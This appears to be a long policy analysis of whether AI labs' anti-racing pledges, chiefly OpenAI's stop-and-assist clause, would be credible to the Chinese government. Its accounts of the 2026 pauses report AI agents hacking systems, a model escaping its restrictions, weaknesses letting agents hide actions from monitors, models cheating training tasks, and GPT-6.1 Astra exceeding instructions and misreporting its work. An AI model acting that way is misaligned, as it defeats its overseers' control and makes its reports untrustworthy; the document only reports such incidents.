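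OpenAI is a Delaware company with headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states examined the plan. They settled on different terms in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, including the right to appoint and remove its directors, although it owns only about a quarter of the stock.

In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice also announced that the new company would use the principles in the "OpenAI Charter" to carry out its mission. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The commitment to use the Charter's principles is probably the closest the stop-and-assist clause has come to having legal force since the restructuring, because a state official could in theory ask why OpenAI was ignoring one of them.

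The case would be hard to win. OpenAI could reply that staying at the cutting edge is also one of the Charter's principles. Much would also depend on whether stepping aside was a question of safety or of business strategy. If the directors treated it as a safety question, they would have to ignore the shareholders' losses, whereas on most other matters they can decide how to weigh shareholders against everyone else. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could simply rewrite the Charter. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but removing two sentences about a hypothetical competitor may not count as significant.

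OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, senior people at the company must report to the attorneys general of California and Delaware every quarter on progress towards the mission, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice of any restriction on its governance rights. Either attorney general can go to court over a dispute. The states would therefore have a few weeks to object if the company tried to take away the Foundation's power to invoke the clause, but they would get no such notice if the Foundation kept the power and never used it.

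Critics doubt that the non-profit would hold the company to the promise. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's safety committee can stop the release of a new product, but ordering the company to help a competitor would be a much bigger step.

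Most of the people who would make such a decision also have divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from a year after the agreement, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not also on the company's board. The Foundation appointed one of the two, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding an independent member. A vote to invoke the clause would therefore need at least four directors who also owe duties to the company, which would lose from it.

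Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, did not test the clause, because a court could decide whether OpenAI had misused donations without deciding whether it had to stop competing with anyone. Verfassungsblog (2026) described the case as a dispute about charitable trust. Musk argued that he and others had donated money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a public-interest organisation, and that its conversion had diverted charitable assets to private gain. The judge said that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of AI".

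### Left out, but not withdrawn

*Our principles* (Altman, 26 April 2026) lists five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains no promise to stop competing with another project or to assist one. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a broader change since 2018, with more attention to economic benefits and to who holds power.

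The nearest Altman came to the old promise was under "resilience". He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. The differences from the clause are large:

- In 2018 OpenAI said it would help another project to build AGI. In the 2026 version OpenAI waits, works with others on the problem and then carries on building.
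- The 2018 promise had a suggested trigger. The need for collaboration in 2026 has none, so OpenAI would decide both when such a period began and when it was over.
- In 2018 the other project had to be value-aligned. Altman attached no such condition to the "other AGI efforts" in 2026, and he added governments and international agencies.

A Chinese official might prefer the newer wording because, although it is vaguer about what OpenAI would do, it leaves more room for him to take part.

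OpenAI has not withdrawn the clause, but it has shown little sign of using it. Altman didn't mention the Charter in *Our principles*, though he did promise to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said in introducing its public policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. Yet a copy of the Charter page from 24 June still contains the whole clause, along with a statement that the Charter "will guide us" throughout the development of AGI. Delaware's condition might explain why the Charter stayed on the website, but that is a guess.

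OpenAI has also revised its mission statement, a separate text, without changing the Charter. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the change to the company's tax filing for 2024, in which a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity replaced several. The revisions matter to a foreign government mainly as evidence of how often the company rewrites its statements of purpose. It has done so about every 18 months on average, a shorter period than the two years in the Charter's suggested trigger.

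### Has the trigger already been met?

Some critics argued in 2026 that OpenAI should already have stopped competing. They reasoned that the clause applied because OpenAI's leaders expected AGI soon and at least one careful competitor was as close to it as OpenAI.

Much of the evidence for the first step comes from Altman. Not For Private Gain's open letter quotes him saying that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so from January 2027, anyone who still agrees with that forecast gives AGI a better-than-even chance of arriving within two years.

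Before then it is harder to say. Suppose that Altman's "probably" meant a chance $P$ of AGI during a four-year term, and that the chance of its arriving in any given year, if it hadn't already, stayed the same throughout. The chance of its arriving within the first two years would then be

$$1-\sqrt{1-P}.$$

If "probably" meant 60%, the chance over two years was about 37%, which is below the trigger. It reaches 50% only if "probably" meant at least 75%. If AI progress is accelerating, more of the chance falls in the later years, so the two-year chance would be further from the trigger at the start of the term and closer to it towards the end.

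Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the second step, because it is at the frontier and delayed Claude's release. If OpenAI won't recognise Anthropic as a safety-conscious project, it is hard to think of a competitor it would recognise.

OpenAI's best reply is that the clause applies only when another project is ahead, while Altman was talking about AGI in general and, in one of the two remarks, about OpenAI's own ability to build it. If OpenAI thinks it is ahead or level, it can expect AGI next year without having to help anyone. It could also say that Anthropic is careful but not value-aligned, that current systems are further from AGI than they look, or that better-than-even odds were only an example.

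Critics can answer some of this by pointing out that if the trigger was only an example, OpenAI can't insist on it as a minimum. They can add that the clause came from a worry about a race without time for safety precautions, which can happen when neither company is ahead. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing its estimate of how close each leading company is to building AGI, but it isn't obliged to.

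The critics are probably right that, by Altman's own account, AGI is near enough for OpenAI to take the question seriously. But they haven't shown that another project is clearly ahead, which the most natural reading of the clause requires. Their disagreement with others over this also makes the clause harder for a foreign government to rely on. If people who follow the company closely can't agree on whether the condition has been met, an official in Beijing is unlikely to notice when it is.

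### Would helping a competitor concentrate power?

Another, more principled objection to the clause is that if one of the two leading companies gives its staff, chips and research to the other, a single company ends up with most of the world's ability to build AGI. Any mistakes or bad intentions at that company would then matter much more, and outsiders would find it harder to refuse its terms.

Altman has publicly expressed growing concern about this problem. In April 2026 he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and his solution was for no one to have the ring, Euronews reported. In *Our principles* he contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. In September he said that no single country or laboratory should accumulate outsized power, according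 to The Free Press Journal. In its November essay, OpenAI said that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Altman didn't give any of this in *Our principles* as a reason for leaving out the stop-and-assist promise, but it would be a natural one.

In the same 2018 Charter, OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", so it evidently thought the two promises were compatible. Perhaps it meant the requirement that the other project be value-aligned to prevent such concentration, though that one term seems too little to ensure it. The objection is also weaker if OpenAI helps only with safety. For instance, it could share its methods for monitoring AI agents without making the other company's models more capable.

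Competition spreads power only while the competitors stay close together. If AI systems speed up their own development and one company pulls away, a race can also end with a single winner, which would have had less time for testing. So stepping aside certainly concentrates power, while racing might concentrate it later under worse conditions. Which is worse depends mostly on how likely one company is to pull away, and nobody knows that. Readers could reasonably discount OpenAI's view somewhat, since the argument from competition justifies OpenAI continuing its business.

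OpenAI now prefers rules that apply to everyone. In its November essay, it proposed that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Mint reported that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from losing ground. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same. Elsewhere, it has backed compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

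These proposals avoid the concentration problem, because every company slows down and none absorbs another. They also require less of OpenAI on its own than the 2018 clause, under which it would have had to stop even if nobody else did. If governments and competitors never agree on standards, OpenAI can continue and say that it was willing to slow down, although it did pause some work on its own in 2026.

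### How Beijing might read the clause

Outsiders can only infer how the Chinese government would interpret the clause, from its wording and from what the government has at stake.

Read literally, the promise could cover a Chinese project, because OpenAI wrote "project" without limiting its nationality, but in practice the chance is close to zero. The project would first have to overcome China's current lag and get closer to AGI than OpenAI. OpenAI would then have to accept that a project answerable to the Chinese Communist Party shared its values. It could also object that helping such a project would concentrate power in a single country. Even if OpenAI's directors were willing to help, the US government would almost certainly try to stop them from giving advanced AI technology to China.

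An official who wanted to be sure could describe a hypothetical Chinese laboratory with outside inspectors, published safety tests and a commitment to share the benefits, and ask OpenAI whether its promise would apply to that laboratory. A public yes would be far more informative than the Charter, because it would get OpenAI into serious trouble in Washington. An evasive answer would be less informative, because a sincere company would also have good reasons to avoid the question.

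The clause would most likely apply between two American companies, and that case looks worst from Beijing because OpenAI would be helping a competitor advance, rather than just leaving a gap that a competitor might fill. OpenAI could keep its promise in full, and American progress might not slow at all.

With OpenAI's help, the leading company might even speed up. Suppose that company is American and six months ahead of China, and both are advancing at the same speed. If OpenAI's chips and researchers make the leader 25% faster, its lead grows to nine months after a year. If the leader instead tests more thoroughly because it no longer has to compete with OpenAI, and advances 25% more slowly than before, its lead shrinks to three months. The announcement could be identical in both cases, so Chinese intelligence would have to find out what OpenAI's engineers and chips were doing after the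 agreement to tell them apart.

If its nearest competitor stopped competing, the leader would plausibly have less reason to release a model before it was ready. But other American companies would still be trying to catch up, and so would China. If the two best American companies combined and pulled away from the rest at home, China might become the competitor they worried about most. A Chinese planner could reasonably prefer to face two American companies that distract each other and duplicate each other's work.

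How much the promise would reassure China also depends heavily on who runs the project. OpenAI didn't restrict the clause to companies, so it could in principle apply to a project run by the US government. If OpenAI joined one, Beijing would have good reason to treat it as a national programme, whatever the Charter said about benefiting humanity. The clause could also apply to an international project that included Chinese scientists and inspectors. That would be much more reassuring, since China would share the results and could check whether the others had stopped competing, but no such project is close to building AGI.

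## Have the companies held back in practice?

Frontier AI companies have sometimes held back, but they have also weakened their pledges. Foreign analysts can date most of these decisions from public documents, though they usually have to rely on a company's own account of what it stopped.

| Date | Held back | Retreated from a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic keeps Claude off the market | |
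| February 2025 | | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic removes its promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for a month | OpenAI leaves the stop-and-assist promise out of its new principles |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |

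### Anthropic's first delay

Anthropic's delay of Claude, which CSET examined, lasted most of a year. The company finished training a first version in spring 2022 and released the model in March 2023. In an essay that month, *Core Views on AI Safety*, it explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had used Claude for safety research first.

Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot is the clearest case on record of a company choosing to hold back, since no law or accident forced it to wait. The delay probably put Anthropic at a large disadvantage, because ChatGPT became the chatbot most people had heard of. But ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic may have given up more than it meant to.

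People still dispute how far Anthropic promised to keep holding back. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 essay by an Anthropic insider, recalls challenging employees over what looked like a broken promise not to push capabilities forward, and many of them disagreed. Whatever it promised, Anthropic no longer tries to stay behind the frontier. In August 2026 it revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which was already so powerful that Anthropic restricted access to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Amodei conceded in November that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks a leading company is better able to raise its competitors' safety standards.

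### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made a firmer promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards once its models reached thresholds such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. If its models advanced faster than it could put the safeguards in place, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

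Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit.

| | 2023 policy | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When would Anthropic pause? | When a model needs safeguards that aren't ready | When Anthropic considers it appropriate |
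| Does a competitor's progress matter? | Not under the rule itself, though it could be a reason to revise the rule | Yes: Anthropic would not have to pause without a significant lead |
| What about the strictest safeguards? | Anthropic has to have them before it continues | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry |
| What does Anthropic publish? | Key information about its tests | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and safety goals that it grades itself on but that don't bind it |

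The new condition is bad for a country trying to catch up, because a pause becomes less likely as a competitor gets closer. Under the 2023 rule, whether Anthropic had to pause did not depend on how fast anyone else was moving. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has the opposite condition, since on its most natural reading it applies only when another project is ahead. Both companies might therefore have reason to stop if Anthropic had a wide lead over OpenAI, but neither would if they were level.

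Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. It also thought the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, it said a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the highest levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

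This last reason is awkward for Anthropic. If nobody could build the required safeguards, keeping the old promise would have meant stopping, possibly for years. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise at about the time it began to expect that keeping it would require a major sacrifice. Because it did so before reaching those levels, nobody can know whether it would have paused.

In Anthropic's favour, it considered keeping the promise in name only, by defining the highest levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the intent of the policy. A company that cared only about appearances might well have done it. An earlier revision looks worse because of its timing. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote so that one set of security measures no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It published the change and called it minor, but later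 that month it applied those measures to its models for the first time.

Critics and defenders of version 3.0 also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. The insider account *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The account accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the mast. The commenter replied that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had used those words on more than a dozen occasions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old rule as a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its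 commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless.

If Anthropic's warning was clear from the start, a careful reader should have taken the promise to mean "we will pause, provided others are careful too". But Anthropic's main explanation does not fit that exception very well, because in it the company credited OpenAI and Google DeepMind with adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

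### Google's pledge on weapons

Google withdrew a related promise after more than six years. In June 2018, following protests by thousands of employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, it pledged not to design AI for weapons. It let its Maven contract lapse. That October it also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. (It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications.)

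Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

The pledge seems to have restrained Google while it lasted. But it would have given a foreign government little reassurance, because Google could end it at any time and eventually did, partly because of competition between countries.

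### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then gradually restored this work under tighter controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, models learn by trial and error and often learn to cheat. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

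This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused mostly in response to the attack, but also because of its own rules. It couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

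In August, OpenAI acted on a rule much like the one Anthropic had withdrawn in February. This weakens the argument that such promises never affect what a company does. But Axios reported that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework. Since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. It did estimate that its new monitoring, which will continue, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. The commercial delay seems to have been short. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), 16 days after it announced the pause.

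The second pause followed another incident, on 20 September, when a research model in training that was supposed to be offline got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, staff took much longer than they should have.

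OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. For three weeks, an official in Beijing who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought its most advanced training was still paused.

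The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the groups had not checked the fixes.

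OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes exceeded its instructions and gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

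OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was more voluntary than the two pauses, because the model had not broken into anything. It still made commercial sense, since customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI could also keep using the model in its own research, as with any withheld release.

### What Anthropic stopped

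Anthropic's most voluntary act of restraint in 2026 came in April, before that summer's incidents were known. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had frozen, for about a month, all changes to the tasks its models practise on during reinforcement learning. It had been producing these tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of them, including some that a model could pass by cheating, and removed the faulty tasks until it had fixed them. In the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features. It did not publish the cost of these measures or their effect on its next models.

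Anthropic paused more work after discovering that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It stopped external tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped internal ones. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed its own, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

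Outsiders learned of the partial pause only when Anthropic announced it on 31 August. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that, with its safeguards in place, it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models. The partial pause lasted several weeks, so it had probably begun before Anthropic said this. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had stopped some tasks and not all work on a model. But anyone relying on the mid-August statement would have thought the company less cautious than it was.

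Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look careful without slowing so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing to go public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* accused both companies of "paying lip service" to guardrails while continuing their own development.

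The pauses were short, which supports the sceptics. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days. Even if all American progress had stopped on those days, a follower six months behind would still have been more than five months behind afterwards. In fact, each company stopped only part of its work, at different times, while its competitors carried on.

### Scores for other promises

Few researchers have systematically measured whether AI companies keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed up, from 2023 onwards, to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangers. A company got a point for an indicator only if it had published enough evidence by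 the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had joined last, scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

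A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may have acted without saying so, and it has good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores are also generous, because companies that make no images or audio could get full marks for helping people identify AI-generated images and audio.

None of the eight commitments required a company to slow down, so a foreign government can't infer from even a 100% score that a company wasn't racing. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did, and recommended that companies report this in future.

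Companies also report on their own compliance. Anthropic has a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, and in October 2024 it listed several lapses under its Responsible Scaling Policy, including a set of tests completed three days late. In response, it extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. Admitting small failures is a good sign, but an outsider can't know whether the list was complete.

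### Empty promises or changed circumstances?

Anthropic removed its promise to pause, perhaps because it had never intended to keep it. It may instead have been sincere, but seen that its competitors would not stop and concluded that stopping alone would only put less careful companies in the lead. Most of the evidence fits both explanations.

The official from the earlier worked example thought there was a 30% chance that a company was sincere. Suppose he thinks that 60% of sincere companies in Anthropic's position would have withdrawn the promise, and 80% of insincere ones. The withdrawal lowers his estimate to 24%. The company then pauses some training after its models break into other people's computers. He would expect that from 95% of sincere companies, but also from 80% of insincere ones, which don't want lawsuits either. His estimate rises to 28%, almost where it began. (The numbers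 are again illustrative.)

A foreign government would learn more from restraint that an insincere company would have avoided. The best example is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude, but that was more than three years ago, when the company was far smaller. The April freeze is more recent, though fixing faulty training tasks also produces better models, so a company that wanted to race might have done the same. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Amodei's claim would be stronger if Anthropic published when it made these sacrifices and how much it gave up.

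A company that abandons its pledge may have done so because its competitors kept racing, or it may never have meant the pledge. While everyone is racing, the difference matters little to Beijing, because neither kind of company will hold back for long. It matters most when the Chinese government is considering a joint slowdown. If others slow down, a company that gave up its pledge because it was alone should be willing to renew it, but one that never meant it will find another reason to continue.

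Anthropic revised its policy three times between February and the end of May 2026 without restoring the promise. Since then OpenAI has paused twice, and Altman has joined Amodei in calling for slower progress. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. If Anthropic now commits to a pause with a clear trigger, that would be good evidence that competition was the real obstacle. If it waits for a law that Congress may never pass, the sceptics will have the stronger case.

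## How did Beijing answer the call to slow down in September 2026?

Dario Amodei published his call for slower progress on Saturday 12 September 2026. The heads of three competing companies soon backed him, and by Monday Chinese officials and state newspapers had responded. This episode is the closest there is to a test of how Beijing treats an American company's anti-racing pledge, but the test is flawed because Amodei also asked Washington in the same essay to slow China down.

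### What the Americans proposed

Calls for restraint had been growing since July, when employees of the frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking more for preparation than for an immediate slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the debate that followed about when pacing would be prudent and whether it made sense even to prepare for it. The attack on Hugging Face had left many people far more alarmed. OpenAI had trained models for months with access to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack.

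By early September some of the industry's senior figures were saying similar things. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He didn't mention keeping ahead of China in the passage Sloan quoted.

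Six days later Amodei set out a plan in three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for the parts that were legally difficult.
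3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

China is a possible partner in the third step, but it also limits the second. As Kumari notes, Amodei accepted that the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. He wanted that lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

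According to Stan, Amodei therefore asked Washington to ban sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Amodei also wanted to stop unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another without permission. He expected these measures, if carried out well, to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted that passage.

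Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and he promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. With four of the main American developers in favour, a foreign government had less reason than usual to worry that if one company held back, another would do the work instead. But Altman had specifically endorsed pacing, while Musk's post could be read as endorsing everything in the essay, including the curbs on China. Trump rejected a slowdown the next day.

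### Who replied, and to what

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, gave the most authoritative direct reply at a press conference on 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). A fuller version in the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper in the People's Daily group, included his statements that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development (Chen Qingrui, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026).

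Reports differ on what question Guo was answering. ABC News described it as a question about the essay. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) described it more specifically as a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. If so, the fearmongering that Guo complained about was probably about China, not AI. In the remarks that these outlets published, he didn't say whether slower progress would be good or bad, or whether China would take part. He may have been careful because Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump on 24 September, with AI on the agenda, and ruling out a slowdown would have closed off a subject that Xi might want to bargain over.

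China's Commerce Ministry probably didn't comment on the essay. Stan reported that the ministry had called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and remarked that the ministry was treating a personal blog post as White House policy. But nearly the same words appear in the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), dated 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay. In the Chinese text, those words describe the American advisory. The NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, had issued that advisory with the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency to accuse Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation.

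Stan cited a Global Times report on the essay, but that report may have quoted the ministry's earlier statement as background. In July the ministry had already called American threats of sanctions over distillation a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The remark is therefore poor evidence of how the Chinese government reacted to a call for restraint.

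The statement of 9 September does show the ministry's view of one request Amodei was about to make. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had themselves distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also warned that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. China has strong options, and NDTV notes that it could further restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones. In the same statement, though, the spokesperson offered constructive talks with the United States and said that both countries should deal responsibly with the risks of AI.

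Chen Yixin, who is far senior to Guo, runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. He published an essay on AI on 13 September, a day after Amodei's. The two may be unconnected, since a minister would probably have needed more than a day to write and clear an essay. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* reports that Chen cited the power of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He feared for China's critical infrastructure and its political and ideological security, and accused foreign spy agencies of using AI to collect Chinese data.

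In the reported passages, Chen Yixin worries mainly about what hostile people might do with AI that works as intended, whereas Amodei's main example was a swarm of agents that nobody had told to attack. Slower American progress would help with both dangers, but withholding new models from the public, as Musk suggested, would do little about the one that worried Chen.

State newspapers were harsher and more direct than the Foreign Ministry. China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, called the executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, in an editorial quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial compared the proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It saw the proposal as a move from restricting hardware to restricting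 software, since curbs on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. Yet it also recommended that China and the United States cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the two governments' planned talks on AI safety.

A Global Times editorial had already gone further on 13 September, describing the essay as "packed with containment provisions" and, in essence, a "Cold War playbook" for AI. ABC News attributes the Cold War phrase to the newspaper, but Alberto attributed it to Xi. The phrase would count as China's settled position if Xi had said it. ABC News reports only more general appeals from Xi, for a global framework on AI governance among developing countries and for an open-source AI community.

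Those appeals suggest that Beijing was also addressing third countries. Kumari, writing in India, worried that other nations would lose influence over the rules if the United States and China alone set the pace. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson had an answer for such readers, saying that distillation and open models let developing countries share in the benefits of AI. A government that presents itself as the open alternative has a reason to publicly attack an American plan for limits, whatever it thinks of the limits themselves.

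### Doubts about the motive

Many of the Chinese critics doubted that Amodei was motivated by safety. In the Global Times, Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, said that Amodei wanted to cut Chinese companies off from American models and technology to protect Anthropic's commercial advantage. Anthropic charges for access to its closed models, while several Chinese companies release models that anyone can download. These models are improving and are usually cheaper.

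Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, focused on how companies might benefit from the warnings. People's Daily quotes him as saying that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once the public believes that AI will decide the fate of nations, he argues, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and its influence over policy.

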